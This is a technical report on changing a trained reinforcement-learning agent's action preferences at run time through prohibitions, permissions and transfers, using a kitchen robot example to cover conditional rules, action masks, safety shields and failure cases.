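# Adjusting a reinforcement-learning agent's action preferences at run time: prohibiting, permitting and transferring

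## What is being adjusted, and when

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After training, the agent scores each available action and uses the scores to choose what to do next. A person watching the agent can change these scores without retraining it. This suits a robot that shares a kitchen or a workshop with someone whose wishes vary from day to day. In *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays*, Brawer and colleagues (2023) describe a robot they built to accept such changes as spoken commands. They sort the changes into three kinds: prohibiting an action, permitting one, and transferring preference from one action to another.

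### How a trained agent picks an action

At each step the agent receives a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well things went. For a kitchen robot, the state might include an empty bowl on the counter, milk in the fridge and a person at the table. A real robot receives only camera images and other sensor readings. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that theorists often simplify the problem by assuming the agent observes the whole state.

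An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, not only at the next step. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) give the usual formal version of this objective in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, including a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much distant rewards count relative to immediate ones. In this report, the base policy is the policy that training produced, before anyone alters its output.

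Suppose the robot is helping with breakfast and can do one of four things. In the state just described, its base policy gives these numbers:

| Action | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 2.30 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Pour cereal | 1.79 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Tell the person what to do | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Wait | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 |

The last column is the easiest to read: the four probabilities sum to one. Most neural networks arrive at them indirectly. The network's last layer produces logits, which are scores that can take any value, and a function called the softmax converts them. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

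p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), summed over every available action b

Here z(a) is the logit of action a. The exponentials in the table add up to 20, so fetching milk has probability 10/20. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives another example, where logits of 3.0, −1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.932, 0.017 and 0.051. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

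Other agents score actions with Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this as the immediate reward for the action plus the expected sum of later rewards. A Q-value is therefore a forecast of reward. Once a person lowers it to discourage an action, it no longer forecasts that reward and only serves to rank the options.

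In this report, an action preference is a number that a base policy assigns to an action in a given state, such as a probability, a logit or a Q-value. These quantities are on different scales, so subtracting 0.2 from a probability of 0.50 is a large change, while subtracting 0.2 from a Q-value in the hundreds may have no visible effect.

The agent still has to use its numbers to choose one action. If it samples at random according to the probabilities, it fetches the milk about half the time over many visits to this state. If it takes the top action, it fetches the milk every time, since 0.50 is the largest entry. This difference matters to anyone who wants to alter the outcome. Suppose a person cuts the score for milk from 0.50 to 0.35 and rescales the four numbers so that they sum to one again. Milk is now 0.41 and cereal 0.35. A sampling robot fetches milk somewhat less often, but a robot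 that takes the top action behaves as before. If the person instead cuts the score to 0.25, cereal leads after rescaling, 0.40 to 0.33. The sampling robot then fetches milk a little less often still, and the other robot always fetches cereal.

Some agents mix the two methods. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the top action but, with a small probability ε, picks an action uniformly at random. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this rule as a widely used way to explore during training. If an engineer leaves the rule on after training with ε at 0.1, each of the four actions keeps at least a 2.5 percent chance of being chosen, however low its score. The robot would still sometimes fetch milk even if milk were ranked last.

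The four breakfast actions are also coarse. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) also use the example of a household robot, whose actions could be low-level (motor commands to the joints) or high-level (going somewhere, picking something up). "Fetch milk" is high-level, and another controller has to turn it into movements. Much of the recent research on steering robots deals with motor commands, and with policies that learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, so its results apply to the kitchen robot only by analogy.

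### Where the adjustment sits

An adjustment is a change to action preferences made outside the agent's weights, the internal numbers that training sets. The person who makes it is the observer. It slots into the agent's ordinary cycle between scoring and acting:

1. The state arrives.
2. The base policy scores the available actions.
3. The adjustment changes some of the scores, if its condition holds in this state.
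4. The robot picks one action from the changed scores and carries it out, which leads to a new state.

All this happens at run time, while the agent is acting and its weights are fixed. The base policy retains nothing from step 3, so if the same state recurs, it gives milk 0.50 again and the adjustment must be reapplied. The adjustment also has an indirect effect, because a robot that no longer fetches milk will end up in situations that its own choices would rarely have produced, and training may have prepared it poorly for them.

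A prohibitive adjustment lowers the preference for an action, to zero if the observer wants, and a permissive adjustment raises it. A transfer adjustment moves preference from a named source action to a named target, for instance from fetching the milk to telling the person where it is. Brawer and colleagues call all of these overlays, and they call the prohibitive kind "prohibitory".

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, identify three places where outside information can enter an agent: the reward it receives, its internal processing, and its selection of an action. Run-time adjustment belongs at action selection. The terminology is less settled. Brawer and colleagues call their method policy shaping, a name for techniques that combine a person's judgement of actions directly with the agent's own policy. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi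 would not use the name for every case. They argue that when a person labels an action "bad" and the system removes it from the list, the change biases the agent's selection but leaves its policy alone. They are right about the mechanics, since no prohibition changes the robot's trained preference for milk.

### One request handled five ways

The person at the table says "stop fetching the milk".

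With a run-time adjustment, the observer or the software sets the preference for fetching milk to zero. The remaining probabilities rescale to 0.60 for cereal, 0.30 for telling the person what to do and 0.10 for waiting, and the robot picks from those at its next decision. If the robot is already halfway to the fridge, changing its preferences does not by itself interrupt the trip.

Retraining changes the policy's weights. In the version that Metz and colleagues formalise, the person's feedback first updates a reward model, a learned estimate of what people want, and the policy then trains against that model. Other methods train the policy on corrected examples from a human expert. Either way, the base policy itself changes, and might score milk at 0.02 instead of 0.50. The change may also affect situations nobody mentioned, which is useful if the person dislikes milk but a problem if the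 carton was just empty that morning. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) notes the practical drawback that every change in conditions requires new data and a new deployment.

Reward shaping adds extra reward or penalty during training. For example, a designer might subtract a point each time the robot fetches milk. This influences behaviour only through further learning. An agent whose weights are fixed does not use its reward to choose actions, so a penalty added at run time would not change what it does.

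In a full takeover, the person drives the robot by remote control. The milk stays in the fridge because the person never steers towards it, but the person also has to do everything else. *RoboPrompt* (2026) lists specialised hardware and operator training among the obstacles to correcting robots this way at scale. Takeover can also be partial. In *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions*, Sheidlower, Aronson and Short (2023) study a user who controls some of a robot's movements while its learned policy controls the rest. When the person lets go, the robot acts on its old preferences again.

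A stop button halts the robot partway to the fridge, which an adjustment may fail to do, but it also halts work on the cereal. Pressing it gives the robot no information about which action was wrong or what should replace it, so after a restart the robot is as likely to go for the milk as it was before. A kitchen should have both a stop button for emergencies and a way to adjust the robot's preferences when it needs redirecting but is otherwise doing acceptable work.

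### Why change preferences at run time

Speed is the most obvious reason. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the robot changed its motion an average of 1.7 seconds after a spoken request ended. A language model took 1.3 seconds of that to interpret the request, and the motion planner took 0.4. That robot followed planned trajectories and had no reinforcement-learning policy, so the figure mostly reflects the time needed to interpret speech. Changing four numbers afterwards takes almost no time. Working out what to ask for can take longer. Kwon and colleagues needed 40 to 80 seconds to write each one-sentence correction for a real robot arm, after watching it fail, and then reused the sentence over ten trials. They wrote the corrections themselves, so a person new to the robot might be slower.

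The adjustment is reversible because it leaves the weights unchanged. Deleting the prohibition returns the robot's preference for milk to exactly 0.50, whereas undoing a round of retraining means restoring an old copy of the weights or training again. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Policy Steering*, make a related case for robot arms. They steer a fixed base policy with two small added models and report that the base keeps its broad abilities, including recovery from failures that the new training examples never covered. *VLS* (2026) goes further and treats keeping the base policy fixed as a principle, so that only the constraints applied at run time can vary. Deleting a prohibition restores the robot's preferences but doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as pouring cereal.

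A written adjustment also leaves a record that people can read. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses rules that each name an action and describe the states where the rule applies. While the policy runs, the system enforces the actions that positive rules prescribe and blocks those that negative rules name. These rules come from an analysis of the policy's own behaviour, but an observer's instructions fit the same form. People can read through the list to find the rule that stopped the agent from choosing milk, whereas they couldn't find the reason by reading a change in a network's weights. The list covers only what the observer changed and doesn't explain why the base policy scored milk so highly.

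### What no adjustment can supply

Changing the robot's preferences changes how likely it is to choose each action it already has. If the robot spills cereal whenever it pours, raising the preference for "pour cereal" from 0.30 to 0.90 produces more spills. Changing preferences also can't add an action the robot was never given, such as heating oatmeal.

Kwon and colleagues tested where this boundary falls, using pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They added a short push to those commands, such as "down, more" for half a second, then left the policy to finish the task alone. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, the correction raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 of 30 trials to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with or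 without the correction, because the policy could complete at most one step of either task. Even a correction that can push the arm into movements the policy would never have produced, which reweighting a list of actions cannot do, could not make up for a missing plan.

A missing skill is easy to mistake for a wrong preference, since in both cases the robot does something unwanted. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) studies robots that generate several candidate actions and let a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, choose the best. When the base policy could not do the task, every candidate was bad, and a model with poorly calibrated confidence could pick one anyway. The paper adds a "none of the above" option. If that is the only option left, the robot asks a person to step in, and the corrections are used for further training. An observer with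 a list of rules also needs a way to reject every available action. If raising the preference for one action after another brings no improvement, it makes sense to stop adjusting and retrain.

Even when the agent has the skill, a change that helps in one situation can do harm in another. Kwon and colleagues replayed a correction on all 50 attempts at a simulated task, putting a mug in a microwave. Of the 9 attempts that had failed without the correction, 5 succeeded with it, but 8 of the 41 that had succeeded without it now failed. The observer therefore has to specify when an adjustment applies as well as what it changes.

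## Turning an instruction into a conditional rule

A person or a language model has to translate an instruction like "don't use the stove while I am near it" into tests that a robot's software can run. The software can test, for example, whether a distance is below one metre, or whether the next action on a list is "light the burner". The result of the translation is a conditional rule, which pairs an adjustment with a condition. The condition is a statement about the state or the action that must be true for the adjustment to apply.

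### Working through the stove request

Suppose the kitchen robot's actions include lighting a burner, putting a pan on it, stirring the pan and turning the burner off. "Use the stove" is not on that list, so the observer has to decide which actions it covers. Including all four would be dangerous, because if someone walked over while a burner was lit, the rule would stop the robot from turning it off. The rule should cover the first three actions but not turning the burner off.

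The condition also needs state features, the parts of the robot's situation that it refers to. "Near" requires the distance between a person and the stove, plus a cut-off, say one metre. "I" is harder to translate because it may not mean only the speaker. If it does, the robot has to distinguish the speaker from other people. If the instruction is meant to prevent burns, the speaker probably means anyone, and the robot only needs to detect people, not identify them. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, point out that designers can't know in advance which concepts are irrelevant to a task, especially when users want it done differently. The robot could ask whether the speaker means only themselves or anybody.

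With "anybody" as the answer, the rule might look like this in Prolog, a programming language that works with facts and if-then rules:

```
prohibit(Action) :-
    member(Action, [light_burner, place_pan, stir_pan]),
    distance(person, stove, D),
    D < 1.0.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas between lines mean "and". Prolog searches for values of the capitalised names that make every line true. When a person stands 0.8 metres from the stove, Prolog finds all three actions, and the software lowers the robot's preference for each.

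A small change in wording can spoil the rule. The table compares the rule with a version that is too broad, "no stove actions while anyone is in the kitchen", and one that is too narrow, "no lighting a burner while anyone is within 0.3 metres".

| Situation | One-metre rule | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 3 m away; robot about to light a burner | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Person 0.8 m away; robot about to light a burner | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
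| Person 0.2 m away; robot about to put a pan on a lit burner | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Person 0.8 m away; robot about to turn a burner off | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

Under the wide rule, the robot can't make a hot breakfast for a person sitting at the table, and a lit burner stays lit. The narrow rule lets the robot put a pan down beside someone's hand. Even the one-metre rule only allows the robot to turn the burner off. If the observer wants the robot to turn it off when someone approaches, they need a second rule with the same condition that raises the preference for that action.

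In *Learning Human Intention for Taskable Agents*, a master's thesis on instructing drones, Haije (2019) distinguishes two errors. A plan is overconstrained if the person would have accepted it but the constraints exclude it, and underconstrained if the constraints allow it but the person would not have wanted it. In the thesis's example, a commander orders a surveillance drone to report every person or object it detects. The drone reaches a marketplace and sends hundreds of notifications, which is an underconstrained plan. The annoyed commander responds by setting a very strict time limit, which makes the opposite error by excluding slightly slower flights that would have been fine.

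Haije's formal target is for the constraints to allow only plans the person intended. A rule that blocked nearly everything would come close to meeting that target, so it makes sense to count the acceptable actions a rule blocks as well as the bad ones it lets through.

### How long the rule lasts

The word "while" determines when the rule stops having an effect. Once everyone is more than a metre away, the robot's original preferences apply at its next decision. The rule stays on the list, though, so it will apply again if someone comes within a metre tomorrow. The speaker may have wanted that, or may have been worried only that morning because they were carrying a toddler.

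A rule therefore needs an expiry as well as a condition. It might expire at the end of the meal, on a set date, or when someone withdraws it. For a preference mentioned partway through a task, the end of the task is a reasonable default. A safety rule should stay until a person removes it, because someone could get hurt if it lapsed unnoticed.

Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, object to methods that use a correction once and then discard it, because the person has to repeat it in the next session. In their system, a large language model writes control code for a robot arm and a person corrects it in ordinary language. The system condenses each correction into a short rule or code pattern and stores it in a library, which the model reads before it writes new code. Six people tried this on two related tasks, standing a cup upright on a table and standing a box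 upright on a shelf. The system requested help an average of 4.67 times per trial with an empty library and 0.83 times with the library from the person's previous task. With that library, three of the six people did not have to correct it at all.

Those corrections mostly concern technique. "Grasp the cup from the top" will probably still be good advice next week, whereas the stove request depends on who is in the kitchen and why. Storing both indefinitely would spare people some repetition, but the robot could end up following wishes they no longer have.

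### The breakfast robot

Brawer and colleagues built their overlays from if-then rules, and people can read the active rules to see the robot's current strategy. Each spoken command has to follow a template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for the details. A simple language model then maps the command to a Prolog rule. Templates make the translation predictable, but the speaker can only use phrasings that someone planned for.

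In their test task, a person and the robot made breakfast. They prepared a main dish, either one of six kinds of oatmeal or a bowl of cereal, and one of five microwaveable side dishes. There were 35 possible meals, and the right one depended on what the person wanted. The researchers ran the task in simulation and on a physical robot. The physical robot located ingredients by colour masking, which picks out the parts of a camera image that fall within a chosen range of colours.

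The rules covered prohibiting, permitting and transferring. A transfer, for example, could have the robot talk the person through a step instead of doing it itself.

Three case studies show the action sequence that the base policy would have produced alongside the one produced after the person stepped in. Plots show when each rule was active, so a reader can match a change in the robot's behaviour to a particular rule. These results are good evidence that spoken rules can redirect a trained policy partway through a task, but weaker evidence of how much the rules achieve by themselves, because the modified sequences also include corrective actions. The researchers describe the tasks as proofs of concept. A known menu and ingredients that a camera can find by colour make the rules' conditions much easier to check than in an ordinary kitchen.

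Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, say that the overlay system reduced the number of corrections people had to give, and that how users perceive such systems still needs study. They ran an experiment with 26 people. Each participant chose one of four preferences for a robot learning to cross a grid, such as passing obstacles clockwise, and then watched four versions of the robot, which varied in whether they took the preference into account and whether they explained their choices. Participants rated how well they understood why the robot moved as it did, how well they could predict its next move, and whether it behaved as they expected.

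The version with both features did better than the version with neither on all three ratings. Taking the preference into account without explaining anything made no significant difference. People may not notice when a robot is following their instruction, or the preference may not have changed this robot's behavior much, since it took the preferred action only when that action scored at least as well as its own choice. Either way, the stove robot could easily say "I'm waiting because you're close to the stove" whenever the rule changes what it does.

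### When a condition is partly true

A person standing 1.2 metres from the stove is fairly near it. The overlay system can handle cases like this because a rule's condition can have a value such as 0.7, not just true or false, and a prohibition lowers an action's probability according to that value.

That number may measure vagueness, meaning that the robot knows exactly where the person is and "near" describes that spot fairly well. It may instead measure uncertainty, meaning that the camera's view is poor and there is a 70 percent chance that the person is within one metre. The uncertain case requires a method that can calculate the probability of a logical statement as well as whether it is true. Zhang, Khandelwal and Stone describe rule-based methods that can do both.

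Scaling a prohibition by the degree to which its condition holds can be far too lenient when someone might get hurt. Suppose the base policy gives lighting the burner a probability of 0.40, and the software multiplies that by 0.3 because the condition holds to degree 0.7. This gives 0.12, or about 0.17 after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. A robot that samples its actions will then light the burner about one time in six. If it faces the same choice ten times while the person stands there, it has about an 84 percent chance of lighting the burner at least once.

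That may be acceptable for a mild preference about noise or clutter. To prevent burns, the software should apply the full prohibition once the probability that someone is near passes a low threshold, perhaps 0.1. The robot will sometimes wait when nobody is there, but this is a minor drawback.

With a single sharp cut-off, someone shifting their weight one metre from the stove could switch the rule on and off several times a minute. The usual remedy is two cut-offs. The rule might start to apply when the person comes within 1.0 metre and stop only when they are more than 1.3 metres away.

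### Keeping the rules in a graph

A household may end up with dozens of rules that refer to the same people, appliances and times of day. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, propose storing this information in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about things and how they relate. The agent consults the graph each time it acts, so people can change its behaviour by editing the graph instead of the policy's weights.

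Their graph holds three kinds of entry:

- **Applicability rules** describe when an action makes sense, such as putting only dishwasher-safe items in the dishwasher.
- **Hard constraints** forbid an action outright in certain states. A tool might be off limits until a supervisor approves its use.
- **Soft preferences** attach a cost to actions that are allowed but unwelcome, such as noisy ones at night.

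The stove request belongs among the hard constraints rather than the applicability rules, which guide the policy without forcing it to comply. Before each action, the software reads the current graph, removes the forbidden actions and lets the policy choose from the rest, so an edit takes effect at the next decision. If the graph lists the stove, the toaster and the kettle as heat sources, the observer can extend the rule to all of them by changing one word.

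Soft preferences are the weaker part of the proposal. One version subtracts a penalty for unwelcome actions from the agent's reward. Like reward shaping, this would not change a policy whose weights are fixed. The other version reweights the allowed actions directly, which works at run time. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that some preference edits will need limited further training, as may edits that introduce a new kind of object or feature. Their position paper has no experiments, so it is still unclear how well a policy performs after a series of edits.

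They also would not let the agent work from written English, because ordinary language is ambiguous and software needs criteria it can check. They would still let people write edits in plain language, provided something translates them into the graph. The breakfast robot has a similar division, taking spoken commands from people and using Prolog internally.

### Learning the condition from examples

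Sometimes people know what they want in each situation but can't state the rule behind it. In a thesis written at Radboud University and the Dutch research organisation TNO, Haije suggests learning the rule from their choices and tests this with a simulated reconnaissance drone.

Seven features described each mission, including the time of day, the weather, the terrain and whether there were reports of enemy tanks. Each feature had two possible values, which gives 128 combinations. Three participants each set seven constraints for every combination, such as the drone's speed, how far it should stay from a tank and whether it could fly over the village. Haije then trained a separate model for each person to predict these constraints from the mission's features.

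The measure of success was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The best method averaged 0.95 with the mission features as input and 0.60 without them. A model without the features can't tell one mission from another, so the gap shows how much these people's wishes depended on the situation, which is a good reason to attach conditions to rules.

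The result is weaker evidence about whether the method would work in a home. The study had only three participants, who saw each mission's starting position but never watched the drone fly. They therefore recorded what they expected to want, which may differ from what they would have wanted after seeing the outcome. The 128 missions covered every combination of the chosen features, so the scores don't measure how the method performs when something else matters, such as a strong wind.

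Learning from examples also requires a lot of input, since seven constraints for each of 128 missions comes to 896 choices per person. Few people would answer that many questions about a stove, so a one-line rule works better there. Learning from examples makes more sense for wishes that depend on many things at once and come up often, such as how closely a robot should follow someone around the house.

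A learned model is also harder to correct. The observer can delete a Prolog rule, but the method behind the 0.95 score combines many small decision trees, and no single line in it corresponds to "stay away from the village at night". Other researchers have studied learned rules that people can inspect. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* extracts such rules from a policy's behaviour, and *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) lets users edit a tree-shaped policy through a graphical interface.

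### Connecting the words to the sensors

The stove rule depends on a detector that measures where people are, no matter how someone arrives at the rule. Connecting the terms in a rule to things the robot can sense is called grounding. Khandelwal and colleagues call grounding failure "a central risk" of their proposal because even a correct edit may change nothing, or change the wrong thing, if its terms don't match what the agent can observe.

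If the camera fails to detect people near the stove in 5 of every 100 cases, the rule will not apply in those five cases, however carefully it is written. The detector may also mistake a coat on a chair for a person and keep the robot away from the stove all morning. If the reading is half a second old, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved 0.7 metres since it was taken, so someone who appears to be 1.5 metres away may already be inside the one-metre limit.

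The Prolog rule above has a less obvious flaw. If the camera loses sight of the person, the software has no distance to give Prolog. Prolog treats a statement it cannot prove as false, so the prohibition doesn't apply and the robot can light the burner even though the person may still be nearby. A safer version prohibits the three stove actions unless a recent reading shows that the area around the stove is clear. The robot will then stop cooking whenever something blocks the camera, which is annoying but much better than risking lighting a burner near someone.

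When a rule seems to fail, the observer needs to know whether to fix the rule or the detector. Chen and colleagues give their language model an execution trace, a record of what the program did and what the robot sensed, to help it find the cause of a failure, such as a drawer that was not open enough. But their system also depends on a detector to decide when to ask for help. In the six-person study, a model that answers questions about images checked each step, and the participant could offer a correction only if that model reported a failure, so any failure it missed went uncorrected.

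The stove robot could keep a similar record by saving the measured distance each time it tests the rule. If the logged distance is 2.4 metres when someone was standing at the stove, the camera needs checking and the rule can stay as it is. If the logged distance is 0.8 metres and the robot lit the burner anyway, the fault is in the rule or in how the software applies it.

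## Prohibiting an action

A soft prohibition makes an action less likely but still possible, while a hard prohibition, or action mask, sets its probability to zero. In both cases the software then renormalises the probabilities, rescaling them so that they sum to one.

### Making an action less likely

A soft prohibition needs two numbers between 0 and 1. The strength *w* is how firmly the observer wants to discourage the action, and *d* is the degree to which the rule's condition holds. The software multiplies the action's probability by 1 − *wd*, leaves the other probabilities alone, and divides everything by the new total:

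p′(a) = p(a) × (1 − wd) / total, for the prohibited action

p′(b) = p(b) / total, for every other action

The formula is a standard way to write such a reduction and may differ in detail from the one in the breakfast robot's overlays.

Suppose the observer sets the strength for fetching milk to 0.8 and the condition is fully true. The last column shows a mask for comparison.

| Action | Before | After an 80% cut | Renormalised | With a mask |
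|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Pour cereal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Tell the person what to do | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.10 |

Renormalising restores some of the probability, so an 80 percent cut lowers the chance of fetching milk by only two-thirds. The cut has even less effect on an action that the base policy strongly favours. If milk had started at 0.95, the same cut would have left it at 0.79. The odds do fall by 80 percent, from 1:1 to 0.2:1 in the table and from 19:1 to 3.8:1 in the second case. An observer who wants a particular probability therefore has to calculate the cut that produces it. Lowering milk from 0.5 to 0.10, for example, takes a cut of about 89 percent.

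If the agent produces logits, adding the natural logarithm of 1 − *wd* to the milk logit has the same effect, and *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) writes its masks this way. Here 1 − *wd* is 0.2 and its logarithm is −1.61, so the logit falls from 2.30 to 0.69. Multiplying a logit or a Q-value by 0.2 would be a mistake, because both can be negative. For example, multiplying a Q-value of −10 by 0.2 gives −2, which moves the action up the ranking. For Q-values, the observer can instead subtract a fixed amount based on the gaps between the actions' values.

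### Removing the action

When *wd* reaches 1, the logarithm becomes minus infinity and the softmax gives the action a probability of zero. Setting an action's Q-value to minus infinity also works, since every other action then ranks higher. In practice, programmers often use a large negative number instead. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −100,000,000 as an example. Masking one of four equally likely actions this way raises the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to about 0.33.

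The mask has to cover every way the agent can pick an action. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent must also choose its random actions from the allowed ones.

Software can instead let the agent choose an action and then overrule it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a post-posed shield, which substitutes a fallback proven safe if the chosen action isn't verified as safe. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to language-model agents with fixed weights, using code that can rewrite or veto an action before it takes effect.

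Overriding an agent's choices makes its logs harder to use. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman et al., 2019) describes a Microsoft system that learned which help to offer customers. The system logged each action with the probability of choosing it, so that analysts could estimate how well a different policy would have done. When software downstream of the policy overrode a choice, the correct probability was hard to recover. The team therefore applied its most important rules before the policy chose, so that it picked only from permitted actions. They also logged the full list of candidate actions, which let analysts study what would happen if a rule changed.

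### What the agent does instead

Renormalising distributes the probability taken from the prohibited action among the other actions in proportion to their existing probabilities. Pouring cereal was twice as likely as telling the person what to do, and it remains so after either kind of prohibition. The base policy's second choice therefore largely determines what the robot does instead. A robot that always takes its most probable action will now pour cereal every time. If the person stopped the milk because they had decided on toast, pouring cereal is no better.

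The second choice may also be poor. An agent usually gets less practice with actions it ranks low, so its scores for them may be less reliable.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the agent's own ranking to replace a prohibited action. If the shield allows the agent's choice, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues specified the replacement themselves in two of their three experiments with Atari video games. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's chosen action without the command to fire, so the agent still moved as it had chosen. Where no single replacement suits every case, the observer can at least check the renormalised numbers before switching the rule on.

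### Choosing between a soft and a hard prohibition

As with the burner, small probabilities add up over repeated choices. If a prohibited action keeps a 2 percent chance at each step, a robot that samples its actions has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, chance of taking it at least once in 50 steps. The observer would have to lower the chance per step to about 0.02 percent to bring that down to 1 percent, and would need a mask to rule the action out entirely.

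A soft prohibition suits a mild preference because the agent can still take the action when the base policy strongly prefers it. A person who finds the blender annoying may still want a smoothie when there is nothing else for breakfast. This works as intended only if the robot samples its actions. If the breakfast robot always takes its top-ranked action, any cut above 40 percent has the same effect as a mask, and a smaller cut changes nothing.

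The observer's confidence in the rule also matters. *CAMEL* (2025) points out that hard masks assume a precise boundary between valid and invalid actions, whereas prior knowledge often suggests only that some actions are worse than others. The Microsoft team found the same when they reviewed their old rules. One essential rule required the system to provide a human agent, and do nothing else, when a customer asked for one. Most of the other rules were guesses by the original developers, such as preferring step-by-step dialogues to support articles. The team kept only the essential rules as hard prohibitions and let the policy learn whether the guesses were right.

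Where software can estimate risk, the observer can set a threshold and mask every action whose risk exceeds it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in small grid worlds, using a model of the environment to calculate the risk of every action in every state. In a world with slippery ground beside lava, the threshold determined how far the agent stayed from the lava. A household robot rarely has such a complete model, so its risk estimates would be rougher and its threshold should be lower.

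### When the rules forbid every action

Several prohibitions together can leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose one rule forbids fetching milk, another forbids pouring cereal, a third forbids talking because a baby is asleep, and a fourth forbids waiting because breakfast is late. If these are the robot's only actions, the remaining probabilities sum to zero, and the software can't renormalise them without dividing by zero.

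When all four actions are prohibited, the robot's behaviour depends on implementation details that the observer may never see. If the software replaces each logit with the same large negative number, the softmax makes all four actions equally likely, and the robot takes a forbidden action at random. If the software sets every Q-value to minus infinity, the robot may take whichever action comes first in the list, which in the table is fetching milk. Failures of soft prohibitions are harder to notice. Cutting all four probabilities by 80 percent and renormalising restores the original values, so the prohibitions have no effect.

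The software should check for an empty list of permitted actions and switch to a safe default. This default has to depend on the state. When a pan is on a lit burner, for example, waiting is dangerous, and turning the burner off would be better. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car whose mask removes unsafe lane changes. If no safe action remains, adaptive cruise control takes over and keeps the car at a distance from the one ahead. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a train can always brake with maximum force, and the method requires a proof that some permitted action exists in every state the safety conditions cover.

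Even without a proof, designers can ensure that enough actions remain allowed. The Microsoft bot had to show six suggestions, so the team passed 18 candidates to the rules, the minimum that left six in the worst case. In the Atari game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues never blocked the action that their classifier scored as least likely to be catastrophic. This guarantees that the agent has an available action, though that action may still be dangerous.

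It is better to prevent the robot from entering such states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) counts an action as safe only if the system can still satisfy its constraints at every later step. By that test, lighting a burner is unsafe if the rules would later stop the robot from turning it off.

### Speeds, angles and other continuous actions

A mask works on a list of separate actions, but many robot commands are continuous, meaning they can take any value in a range. Forbidding an arm speed of exactly 0.80 metres per second is useless because the arm can move at 0.81, so the observer has to forbid a whole range, such as every speed above 0.25 metres per second near a person. The software would then have to renormalise over the speeds that remain. Renormalising is easy when the command is a single speed but hard when it controls the joints of an arm, because their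 safe combinations can form a complicated shape.

Engineers usually let the policy output a command and then correct it. The simplest correction is a limit, such as 0.25 metres per second, which reduces a command of 0.80 to 0.25. A limit distributes probability differently from masking a list of actions, because every command above the limit is moved to the limit itself. If the policy chose speeds evenly between 0 and 1 metre per second, the arm would move at exactly 0.25 three-quarters of the time.

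*CAMEL* instead maps the policy's whole output range onto the allowed range. If that mapping is proportional, a proposal of 0.80 becomes 0.20, but an acceptable proposal of 0.20 becomes 0.05, so the arm slows down even when it was already moving safely. *CAMEL* trains its policy with the limits in place during part of training, so the policy can adapt to them. A policy trained without them might fail to reach the cup.

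When a command has several parts, the usual method is projection, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Suppose an arm is about to move 30 centimetres forward and 40 to the left, but moving more than 15 centimetres forward is unsafe. Projection gives 15 forward and 40 left, which changes the direction of travel. According to *X-Safe* (2026), projection often causes unstable behaviour, both in training and in use. The paper's alternative corrects a command along the direction the policy proposed. In this simplified example, the arm would go 15 forward and 20 left.

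If the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, a tiny change in the proposed command can switch the nearest safe point from left to right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* notes that designers commonly use convex safe regions, which have no holes or dents, so there is only one nearest point.

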